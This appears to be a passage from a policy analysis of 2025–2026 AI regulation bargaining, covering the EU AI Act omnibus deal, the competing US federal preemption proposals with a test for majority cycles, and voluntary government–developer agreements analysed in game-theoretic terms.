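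By 17 April 2026, negotiators had provisionally settled most of the text, leaving five issues open. The hardest was AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Act lists these laws in two sections of an annex. Products under Section A, such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements. Products under Section B are largely exempt, and the EU puts any AI requirements into the product's own law. Parliament wanted to move all twelve laws in Section A to Section B.

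The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) led the push in Parliament, with support from Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz. His coalition partner, the Social Democrats, opposed it and urged their European members to resist, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain argued in a joint paper, *Simplification Without Deregulation*, that the transfer would reduce protection and create the legal uncertainty it was supposed to remove. Agence Europe's *AI omnibus, European Commission confident of agreement* also lists Austria, the Netherlands and Slovakia among the transfer's opponents.

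When the ambassadors met on 22 April, there was "near unanimous opposition" to transferring all or some of the laws, according to the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026). The presidency, which Cyprus then held, prepared a package of six other concessions. The main ones were:

- The Commission could limit the Act's requirements where a product law already had similar ones.
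- A narrower definition of "safety component" would reduce the number of products that counted as high-risk.
- Manufacturers could keep their existing procedures for proving that a product was safe.

The presidency presented the package on 28 April. Parliament's negotiators seemed close to accepting it, but after 12 hours they said it was not enough and asked for another session. In *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, Bracy cites a report that the talks broke down over the transfer at about two in the morning.

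Two days later the presidency asked the governments how much further they would go. Option A would keep the package as it stood. Options B and C would add to the Commission's task of removing overlaps, and B would set a deadline of August 2027 for that task. Option D would transfer only the machinery law.

The negotiators met again on 6 May and agreed early the next morning, after nine hours of talks. The deal transferred the machinery law, kept the other eleven laws in Section A, and included the August 2027 deadline from option B. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*, Arba Kokalari of the EPP, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, complained that the Council had accepted only one of the twelve transfers. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, says that Germany had won over France and Italy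 in the week between the two sessions.

| Issue | Parliament's opening position | Council's opening position | Apparent salience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in products with their own safety laws | Transfer all twelve laws to Section B | Transfer none | High on both sides | Machinery law transferred; ways to reduce overlap for the rest |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | Ban | Ban | High, but little conflict | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
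| Supervision of systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model | National authorities may step in | AI Office alone | Lower | AI Office, with listed exceptions |
| Date for existing systems to mark AI-generated content | 2 November 2026 | 2 February 2027 | Lower | 2 December 2026 |
| Date for each country to set up a sandbox, where companies test AI under supervision | Earlier than the Council's date | 2 December 2027 | Lower | 2 August 2027 |

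Time was short because the postponement could not take effect until the amendments became law. If the talks had failed, the original duties would have started to apply on 2 August. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. They came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

### Middle positions on each issue

On individual issues, the outcomes mostly fell between the two sides' positions. The rules for foundation models combined binding duties with codes of conduct, and the marking date fell between the two proposed dates. Earlier tests on EU laws found the same pattern.

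A single scale from lax to strict fits the packages less well. In 2023 Parliament wanted strict rules on both foundation models and police powers, but the deal was closer to its position on foundation models and closer to the Council's on police powers. In 2026 Parliament wanted laxer rules than the Council for products but stricter ones for marking AI-generated content.

With only two institutions, their positions always lie on one line. A better test is whether the result lies on it too. If the talks had simply moved both sides towards each other along that line, the result would be the same fraction of the way from the Council to Parliament on every issue. For an issue $k$, that fraction is

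$$f_k = \frac{O_k - C_k}{P_k - C_k},$$

where $O_k$ is the outcome, $C_k$ the Council's position and $P_k$ Parliament's. On products, the Council moved on one law out of twelve, which gives 0.08. On marking, the outcome was 62 days earlier than the Council's date, out of a gap of 92 days, which gives 0.67.

Counting laws is a crude measure, because machinery is a large industry and Parliament also won concessions for the other eleven sectors. But those concessions would have to be very valuable to raise the first fraction to the second. A model with a separate scale for each issue can explain the difference if the Council cared more about products, relative to marking, than Parliament did.

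The median government's position is also a poor predictor of the result on machinery. In April nearly every government opposed any transfer, so the median position was no transfer. The outcome moved away from this because Parliament could reject the whole law.

### Procedure and the cost of failure

If procedure alone decided the outcome, whoever drafted the offers should have done well. The 2023 negotiations provide some support for this, since the provisional agreement on foundation models was close to the Commission's compromise. The evidence from 2026 is weaker. The presidency drew up the list of options and thought its April package already met all of Parliament's concerns, yet the final deal also included the machinery transfer.

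The presidency had raised that option before the failed session, in its note of 17 April, which named the machinery law as an example of what the governments might transfer. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* reports that ten countries had earlier asked the EU to clarify how the AI Act overlapped with machinery law. They included Germany, France, Italy and Poland, as well as Spain, which opposed the wider transfer, so machinery was a natural place to look for a concession.

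The order in which issues were settled in the 2023 talks seems to have mattered less than it would have if each agreement had been final. Parliament first got most of what it wanted on foundation models. It could then have held out for more on police powers, but it gave up a good deal there. One possible explanation is that the agreement on foundation models was provisional, so Parliament would have lost it if the talks had failed. Exhaustion and the approaching elections are other possible explanations.

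In theory, the party that needs a deal least gets the most from it. In 2026 failure to agree would have been especially bad for those who wanted lighter rules, because the full high-risk duties would have applied in August. That put the EPP and Germany in a weak position, and they got one law out of twelve. Members who favoured strict rules had less to fear from those duties but did not welcome failure. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green negotiator, said after the breakdown that European companies that had prepared for the rules now faced "regulatory chaos".

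The EPP still gained something by holding out. Its negotiators showed that they would risk missing the August deadline by refusing the April package and letting a week pass, as in Fearon's account of costly delay. Caroli reports that the Commission had at first firmly opposed the transfer but had also begun to soften by the time the talks broke down.

If the 2023 negotiations had failed, the European Union would have had no AI Act for at least another year. France, Germany and Italy would have lost little on foundation models, since having no rules was close to what they wanted. They might therefore have expected a better result than they got. Their position may have been weaker because they needed a fourth government to block the law, or they may have accepted the rules in return for something else.

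### Trades on the record and trades by inference

The best-documented exchange took place within a single chapter of the AI Act. Just before the first December session, Benifei said that Parliament could allow some of the exceptions governments wanted for police if independent supervision came with them. The final text permitted biometric identification for listed purposes and required prior authorisation. Because Benifei stated the terms in advance, this is stronger evidence of a deal than two concessions matched up afterwards.

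A trade between rules for foundation models and police powers can only be inferred. Parliament did better on foundation models and the Council did better on police powers. Tudorache had called the issues interlinked, and France led the request for a broad military exemption while resisting rules for foundation models. This evidence fits a trade, but it fits about as well if each side fought harder on the issue it cared about more. The press reports do not describe any offer to concede one issue in return for the other.

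Caroli describes a trade inside Parliament in 2026. In her account, the left used its political capital to secure the ban on AI systems that create sexual images without consent, and let the right put the full product exemption into Parliament's mandate. The left expected the Council to reject the exemption, so it thought it would lose nothing by conceding it. Caroli knows the process well because she negotiated on the original Act as Benifei's adviser, but this also means she worked for one of the sides she describes. Her account is plausible and explains why a Parliament with many opponents of the exemption approved an opening position that included it, by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

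The left's plan nearly failed when Germany gained support in the Council. Parliament passed the final amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The rise in abstentions suggests the deal had lost some of its earlier support, although the totals do not show who withdrew it or why.

Belgium openly linked the issues in a statement for the Council's minutes, calling the ban a prerequisite for its support (Council of the European Union, *Adoption of the legislative act*, 2026). This is issue linkage in the strict sense, but no one had to concede anything to satisfy Belgium, because both institutions had agreed on a ban before the April session failed. The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) called the ban the package's one widely supported measure.

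Parliament and the Council settled the products issue by compromising on that issue itself. Parliament settled for the transfer of one law out of twelve, and the governments dropped their opposition to any transfer. The Council's notes do not record an offer to trade the transfer for a later marking date or anything else on the list.

### Whether a rejected package came back

In both negotiations, an option returned after one side had refused it. France and Germany tried to remove the tiered approach in November 2023, and a version of it became law. The governments rejected the machinery transfer on 22 April 2026, and their negotiators accepted it 15 days later. The Council of the European Union's *Draft minutes* (2026) list no votes against and no abstentions when the governments adopted the amendments on 29 June. The absence is meaningful because the same minutes list three votes against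 and three abstentions on a farming law.

Neither case shows a cycle. A government could reject the machinery transfer in April and accept it later without changing its preferences, if it most preferred no transfer and least preferred having the original duties apply in August. In April it could still hope for its first choice. After Parliament refused the April package, that hope had faded, and the government would accept the transfer as its second choice. If Caroli is right, Germany also persuaded France and Italy to change their positions, which would be another explanation without a cycle.

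The 2026 talks were also a chance to reopen the agreement on foundation models. The three governments that had resisted those rules in 2023 now worked together on machinery, but the amendments left the rules unchanged, as The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports. Although the Commission had not proposed changing them, Parliament and the Council could add measures it had not proposed, as they did with the ban on sexual images. A majority eager to undo the 2023 deal might have tried. With the August deadline so close, however, even governments that disliked the rules had reason to avoid another dispute.

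The governments' preferences could still have formed a cycle. The presidency asked them which options they could accept, and did not hold votes between each pair. One qualified majority might have preferred option B to D, another C to B, and a third D to C. Only each government's ranking of the options would show whether this was so, and the Council has not published those rankings.

Medical device makers may still get some of the relief that Parliament originally demanded and the governments refused in May, if a separate proposal passes. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the EU's medical device rules that would deal with their overlap with the AI Act (DIGITALEUROPE, *AI omnibus*, 2026). DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, was disappointed that the May agreement left medical devices out. In a statement for the Council's minutes, the Commission said that the amendments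 did not affect its proposal. The policy would complete a cycle only if the proposal passed and a later majority then restored the requirements it had removed.

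## Whether the shifting coalitions over a United States federal law form a cycle

The European Union's institutions twice agreed on a text. In the United States, the White House and members of Congress put forward at least seven plans to limit state AI laws between July 2025 and December 2026, and Congress enacted none of them. The coalitions kept changing, and a senator who had blocked the first plan was leading the negotiations on another a year later. A majority cycle could produce a record like this, but so could several other, more ordinary causes.

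### A test for a cycle

A sequence of proposals is a cycle only if it includes at least three packages and returns to the first. With three packages, one decisive majority (one large enough to win under the actual rules) must prefer the second package to the first, another must prefer the third to the second, and another must prefer the first to the third. The parties' preferences must also stay roughly constant, because otherwise the last majority may just disagree with the first.

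| Other explanation | How it can look like a cycle | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed preferences | An old package returns after an election | New members, or the same members ranking the packages differently |
| New information | Supporters abandon a package they had backed | The switch follows something they learned about its effects or its chances |
| A blocked vote | A package disappears although a majority still wants it | A committee, a minority or the president stopped it |
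| A failed trade | Negotiators announce a package and then drop it | The full package never had a majority |

Failed bills are weak evidence for a cycle. A vote on whether to pass a bill compares it with the status quo, not with rival bills. If three bills fail because a majority prefers the status quo to each of them, the status quo is the majority winner among the four options, and there is no cycle.

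### The moratorium and the executive order

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can limit preemption to state laws that conflict with a federal rule, or it can bar states from regulating a whole subject, with or without a federal rule to replace theirs.

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led a push for a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The House passed a version as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1 (Lennett 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Industry groups and some Republicans had supported the moratorium. According to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*, legislators from both parties, governors, consumer advocates and child-safety groups opposed it, warning that it would remove state protections before Congress had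 replaced them.

The 99–1 vote exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter and narrower version and withdrew her support a day later, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*. Since only one senator voted to keep the moratorium, nearly all of its supporters must have voted to remove it. They may have done so because they expected it to fail anyway, so the vote doesn't show that 99 senators preferred state laws to every form of preemption.

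Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating preemption language again by November. They hoped to put it in the annual defence bill. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said it would be left out for lack of consensus, according to *Bid to Bar State AI Laws Dropped From Defense Bill*, a Particle.news digest of other outlets' reporting.

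President Donald Trump then acted without Congress by issuing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. The order also makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some kinds of federal broadband funding. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. According to the National Law Review, the task force existed by May 2026, but the Commerce Department still had not finished its review of state laws.

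### The drafts of March and June 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework, a short list of recommendations that it wanted Congress to enact by the end of the year. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" but to leave alone general consumer and child protection laws, zoning, and rules on a state's own use of AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Scalise endorsed the framework.

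Blackburn released her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, the same week. It is 291 pages long, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. Lennett describes the draft as an attempt to overcome resistance, including from Republicans, by adding protections for children, intellectual property and conservative speech. It included the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would make online platforms protect users under 17, and the NO FAKES Act, which would make AI companies liable for copying a person's voice or likeness without permission.

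Blackburn and the White House both wanted federal law to override state law, but she wanted companies to accept more in return. Mondaq's *White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework* notes that the framework did not adopt her strict product liability, her detailed audit requirements or her repeal of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post. Her preemption was also narrower, covering only state laws that conflict with the Act, according to Mondaq's comparison of the drafts.

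A third approach came from the House on 4 June. Together with two more members from each party, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws that regulate their use. In exchange, developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over a billion dollars in property damage. Violations would cost up to a million dollars a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

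PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports that developers would also face audits by outside organisations licensed by the federal government. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the audits would take place twice a year and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, into a ceiling, which does not. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption. Later in June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

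### The offer to exchange preemption for child-safety bills

Four days after the House draft, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was negotiating a different exchange, in which it would support KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification requirements if Congress preempted some state AI laws. Blackburn led the Senate side of the talks. Her office said the package would not preempt all laws on AI or child safety, and described its approach as based on subject matter. Biometric Update takes this to mean that states would lose only laws on subjects the federal package covers.

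Two weeks later the talks were in difficulty for three reasons, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). The House and Senate were far apart on the child-safety provisions, the groups campaigning for those provisions disliked preempting state laws, and White House officials disagreed about how much to preempt. Duball's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (2026) reported that Trump met Blackburn and Cruz in the Oval Office on 20 July but did not endorse her package. Politico's sources said Cruz doubted the package's chances in the Senate, while Punchbowl News reported that he would support it.

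### The FRONTIER Act and the November election

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part of their draft that covers advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. It would leave in place state rules for companies that merely use AI, protections for minors and laws of general application. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill had five cosponsors at introduction and 11 by mid-November.

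The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with preemption as a floor, so states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. She was also adding audit and disclosure rules for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop their successors with few people involved. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

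The dispute over preemption continued into December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate at which Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for one consistent national standard. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

| Package | Preemption | Evaluations and audits | Disclosure | Unrelated measures added |
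|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, July 2025 | States may not enforce AI laws for ten years | None | None | Itself an addition to a budget bill |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits against states and loss of some federal money | None | Possible federal standard, unfinished in May 2026 | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | State laws that impose "undue burdens", with exceptions | No detailed audit requirements | No binding duties | Child safety, digital likenesses, energy costs, online speech |
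| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | State laws that conflict with the Act | Audits of high-risk systems for political bias | Not clear from published summaries | KOSA, NO FAKES Act, repeal of Section 230 |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | State laws on model development, for three years | Outside audits and risk assessments | Public frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports | Research funding, education, workforce programmes |
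| White House offer, June 2026 | State laws on the subjects the package covers | Not reported | Not reported | KOSA, NO FAKES Act, age verification |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Outside audits and continuing assessments | Information on models, incident reports | None |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only state laws weaker than the federal one | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement | More incident reporting; disclosure on recursive self-improvement | None |

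### What the added issues did to the coalitions

William Riker, who thought cycles were common, argued that politicians who are losing on one issue start them. They have little to gain by continuing to fight over that issue alone, so they look for a second one that divides the winners. His best-known example is slavery, which opponents of the dominant Democratic coalition kept raising until the party split and Abraham Lincoln won the election of 1860.

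The same thing can happen in the running example. If evaluation depth is fixed at 2, the parties vote only on coverage, and P (5,2) wins. B and C defeat A's proposal to cut coverage to 4. A can then raise the second issue by also offering C a depth of 3, which makes the proposal Q (4,3). C prefers Q to P, so A and C outvote B. B can respond by offering C wider coverage and deeper tests, and the result is R (6,5).

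The supporters of preemption lost the vote of July 2025, and child safety was a promising second issue for them. The Senate had passed a package containing KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, so many opponents of the moratorium must have supported KOSA. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, cosponsors it. IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* observes that Democrats who rejected Blackburn's package would have to explain why they had passed up a law they had long wanted. The offer was also meant for conservatives who distrust AI companies. In *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, Mitchell (2026) reports that one conservative leader called it the White House's last chance to win over part of the "populist AI revolt".

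The new issue won over Blackburn, and perhaps Cruz, but divided the supporters of preemption. The Senate's KOSA gives platforms a duty of care, which requires them to take reasonable steps to reduce harm from features such as endless scrolling. House Republicans left this duty out of their child-safety package. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that wants relief from state AI rules, urged the administration to walk away because the added bills would restrict speech online. Meanwhile, Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, the senators who lead the Judiciary Committee, tried to attach different online safety bills to the defence bill. That would let colleagues vote for child protection without accepting preemption.

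Riker's account doesn't fit perfectly, because Blackburn had been on the winning side in 2025. But KOSA's supporters had also lost, because their bill passed the Senate and then died in the House. So the offer was as much a trade between two groups that each lacked something as a manoeuvre by one side against the other. The NO FAKES Act was supposed to bring in creators and their allies, but there is no public count of the votes it gained or lost.

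Audits and incident reporting worked differently, because they replace some of the state rules that preemption would remove. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside auditing. That agreement did not extend to preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the June draft.

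Trahan's revision may win more support from Democrats but lose the support of her Republican coauthor. Once Democrats take control of the House in January, she will need few or no Republican votes there, so she can pursue a bill that would have had little chance in June.

### State laws and the moving status quo

While Congress debated, the states kept changing the rules that would apply if it passed nothing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became law after the moratorium vote, and by June 2026 Illinois also had a law on frontier models. A senator who chose "no federal law" in July 2025 was therefore choosing laxer rules for frontier developers than a senator who chose it in 2026.

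A change in the fallback can make a party look inconsistent. Party A refuses package P when the fallback is no rules but accepts it when the fallback is strict state laws, although its ranking of the packages never changes.

The White House has tried to push the fallback the other way by opposing state AI rules. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican state bill on frontier models. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but did not pass the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes similar pressure on Republicans in Florida. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a lighter one in May after xAI and the Justice Department sued. EPIC complained that the new version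 dropped important safety and testing requirements.

### How procedure stops a majority from acting

Congress has many ways to prevent a vote. If Obernolte and Trahan had filed their whole draft as one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, because it also covered research funding, teaching and cybersecurity. Each added subject might attract supporters, but it could also give another committee chair a chance to delay the bill. Obernolte and Trahan broke the draft up, and 11 bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules were in the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a hearing in a different committee.

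In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Budget bills like the one that carried the moratorium can pass with a simple majority, so this rule did not defeat the moratorium. But it does apply to an ordinary AI bill, for which the Democrats will need at least four Republicans even with 56 seats. The 60-vote rule makes replacing a law harder but does not rule out cycles, since Greenberg's guarantee for two issues would require 67 votes.

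Trump can also veto whatever Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With 56 seats in the Senate and 259 in the House, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

The president's veto makes it harder for Congress to complete a cycle. Suppose Congress enacted one package, replaced it with a second and then a third, and finally brought back the first. If the same president signed each replacement because he preferred it to the law before, his own preferences would form a cycle. A president with consistent preferences would veto at least one replacement, and Congress would have to override him. He might still sign a law he disliked if it were part of a bill he needed, such as the defence bill, to which supporters of preemption had tried to add their proposal.

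As of 21 July, Duball counted 33 working days left in 2026 that the House and Senate had in common. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, saw little time for a deal before the election, and Zweifel-Keegan suspected that he preferred to wait for a stronger bargaining position. If so, the lack of a deal in the summer reflected what Democrats expected to gain by waiting, whatever they thought of the packages on offer.

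### The case for calling it a cycle

Three plausible rankings, each held by a third of Congress, would be enough to produce a cycle among the packages of 2026. The "child-safety deal" combines preemption with KOSA and related bills, and the "frontier bill" combines preemption with audits and disclosure.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-safety Republicans | Child-safety deal | No federal law | Frontier bill |
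| Supporters of a national AI standard | Frontier bill | Child-safety deal | No federal law |
| Defenders of state laws | No federal law | Frontier bill | Child-safety deal |

The first and second groups prefer the child-safety deal to no federal law. The second and third prefer the frontier bill to the child-safety deal, and the first and third prefer no federal law to the frontier bill. Each option therefore loses to another by two groups to one.

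Some of the history fits these rankings. Blackburn rejected preemption in 2025 and negotiated for it in 2026, which makes sense if she had wanted child protection in return all along. The defenders of state laws fought both the moratorium and the June draft, and they could have preferred the frontier bill to the child-safety deal if the frontier bill left more state laws in place. A cycle would also explain why no proposal held a coalition together for long, even though many in both parties were interested in passing something.

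### The case against

Only one of the changes in the sequence came from a recorded vote in Congress, the Senate's removal of the moratorium in July 2025. The president alone decided on the executive order, and the framework, the two drafts and the reported offer never came to a vote. Nobody has shown that a majority preferred either Blackburn's package or the Obernolte-Trahan draft to the other. A cycle requires a decisive majority at every step, and this sequence does not meet that requirement.

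Changing one group's imagined ranking would also remove the cycle. The James Madison Institute wants preemption but would rather have no deal than accept the child-safety bills. If the supporters of a national standard felt the same, they would rank the frontier bill first, no federal law second and the child-safety deal last. Having no federal law would then defeat each alternative in a majority vote, so Congress would be following majority preference by passing nothing.

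The proposals do not circle back either. The proposed preemption generally narrowed, from all state AI laws for ten years, to laws on model development for three years, to three subjects in the FRONTIER Act, and then to weaker state laws only. Blackburn's March draft was an exception, because it was narrower than the House draft that followed, but nobody returned to the full moratorium. We would expect this pattern if people kept lowering a demand until enough others accepted it.

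The last step also violates the condition that preferences stay constant. Trahan revised her bill after an election that changed who will be voting on it. She may have wanted a federal floor from the start and accepted a ceiling only because Republicans controlled the House.

The record consists mostly of a failed trade and blocked votes, which is not enough evidence to call it a cycle. Congress could still have cyclic preferences that its procedures have hidden. If the next Congress takes up Trahan's version and a member moves to restore the original Section 9(b), the roll call will compare two federal packages directly. Two more such comparisons by the same members would be enough to test three packages for a cycle.

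## Agreements made without a vote, between governments and with developers

A law adopted by Congress or the European Union's institutions binds even the members who voted against it and the companies that lobbied against it. No majority can bind a sovereign government, or a developer that a government has only asked to cooperate, so each party decides whether to join an agreement, on what terms, and for how long.

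Unlike a veto, a refusal to join doesn't stop the others from going ahead, so each party's choice depends on what it expects them to do.

### A cycle among coalitions

Suppose A, B and C are governments that may form a pact to accept one another's safety evaluations. A pact applies one package of coverage and depth to its members, and a government can belong to only one pact. A government outside any pact can set its own rules but loses 8 points because its developers have to repeat every test abroad. A member loses points equal to the distance between its ideal point and the pact's package. In a pact of all three, each member loses another 2 points because three sets of regulators have to agree on every change.

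| Arrangement | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Who would leave it for a new pact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B at (4,2), C alone | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | B and C |
| B and C at (7,4), A alone | 8.00 | 2.24 | 4.47 | A and C |
| A and C at (4,6), B alone | 4.47 | 8.00 | 2.24 | A and B |
| All three at (5,4) | 5.61 | 5.61 | 6.00 | Any pair |
| No pact | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | Any pair |

A's first choice of partner is B, B's is C, and C's is A. Each prefers a pact with either partner to a pact of all three, and prefers a pact of all three to being alone. If A and B form a pact, C offers B a better one, and B leaves A. A then offers C a better one, and C leaves B. B then offers A a better one, and A leaves C, which restores the first pact. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a similar pattern in 1962, among people choosing roommates.

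Better terms would not keep any of the pairs together. If A offers B anything short of B's ideal point, (8,2), C can offer B more by accepting that point. C would then lose 6.71, which is still less than 8. If A has already conceded (8,2) to keep B, A loses 6, and C can tempt A away instead.

### Leaving to avoid the cost

Parties more often leave an agreement because they want its benefits without its obligations. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in environmental treaties. In 1994 he described an agreement as self-enforcing, meaning that it lasts without a court to compel anyone, if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He later added that the members together must not be able to do better by changing the terms. Otherwise they might threaten to punish a defector and then find that they were better off forgiving it.

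Suppose ten governments are deciding whether to require deep evaluations. Each government that requires them loses 3.5, and its tests give each of the ten, itself included, a safety benefit of 1. No government would act alone, since it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. Members of an agreement act only if each gains more from their combined tests than it loses, which takes at least four members.

An agreement of four is self-enforcing. Each member gains 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other three would stop testing, and the one that left would lose its 0.5. A fifth government gains 4 by staying out and would gain only 1.5 by joining, so an agreement of five would break up.

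| Cost to each member | Members in the stable agreement | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Total gain | Total gain if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 |

The table illustrates Barrett's discouraging result that few governments stay in an agreement when cooperation could achieve a lot, so the agreements that keep most governments in achieve little.

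Penalties for staying out can help keep governments in an agreement. In the first row, all ten governments would stay in if outsiders lost more than 2.5. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricts trade with non-members, and Barrett thinks this restriction helps explain its wide membership.

The same penalty would not stop the coalition cycle. A party on its own already loses 8 there, and a larger loss would make the excluded party even keener to break up the others' pact. The pact of all three also meets Barrett's first condition, because any member that left by itself would be worse off, but it fails because two members leave together. With the packages in the table, a charge of 2.5 points for leaving would keep any pact in place once it had formed.

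An observer can also tell the two problems apart. A government that leaves to save money acts alone and hopes the others will carry on, while one in a coalition cycle leaves for another partner, and the partner it abandons is worse off. Such a cycle needs at least three parties that can exclude one another.

### What the recent agreements include

Governments and developers made several agreements without a vote in 2025 and 2026.

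| Agreement | Issues included | Who could refuse | Consequence of refusing | Whether a party could accept terms singly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Transparency, copyright, safety and security | Each developer | The AI Act still applies, and the developer must show compliance another way | Yes, by chapter |
| US testing agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Government tests before and after release, and research | Each developer and the government | The developer releases its models without these tests | Possibly, since each developer has its own agreement |
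| US review framework, August 2026 | Which models to review, how long, and under what security | Each developer | Release without review, with no legal penalty | Unclear, because the text is secret |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits, board oversight | Each developer and the president | No legal consequence | No, although the accord leaves the testing methods open |
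| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Outside evaluators working inside the company | Each developer | The developer keeps its existing practice | Only one issue |
| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | Risks and benefits, warnings of incidents | Either government | No agreed way to warn the other side | Yes, the talks and the warning channel are separate |

None of these agreements sets a compute threshold. European law had already set one, and the American agreements either define the models they cover in other ways or apply to whoever signs.

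### The EU code of practice

Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three separately authored chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while the chapter on safety and security is for the few whose models count as posing systemic risk.

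By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. xAI had still signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta was not on the list.

xAI's objections were to particular issues. It accepted that part of the code promotes safety but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

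Signing the EU code of practice changes how a company deals with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), officials will focus on whether signatories follow the code. A company that doesn't sign must report its own measures and explain how they meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the code's. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. A company that opts out of one chapter loses the benefit of signing for that chapter only. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories could expect smaller fines.

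The law still applies to Meta, so the company is not a free rider in Barrett's sense, and its refusal to sign doesn't make the code less useful to Google or OpenAI. A coalition cycle can't start either, because any provider can sign at any time and existing signatories can't keep it out.

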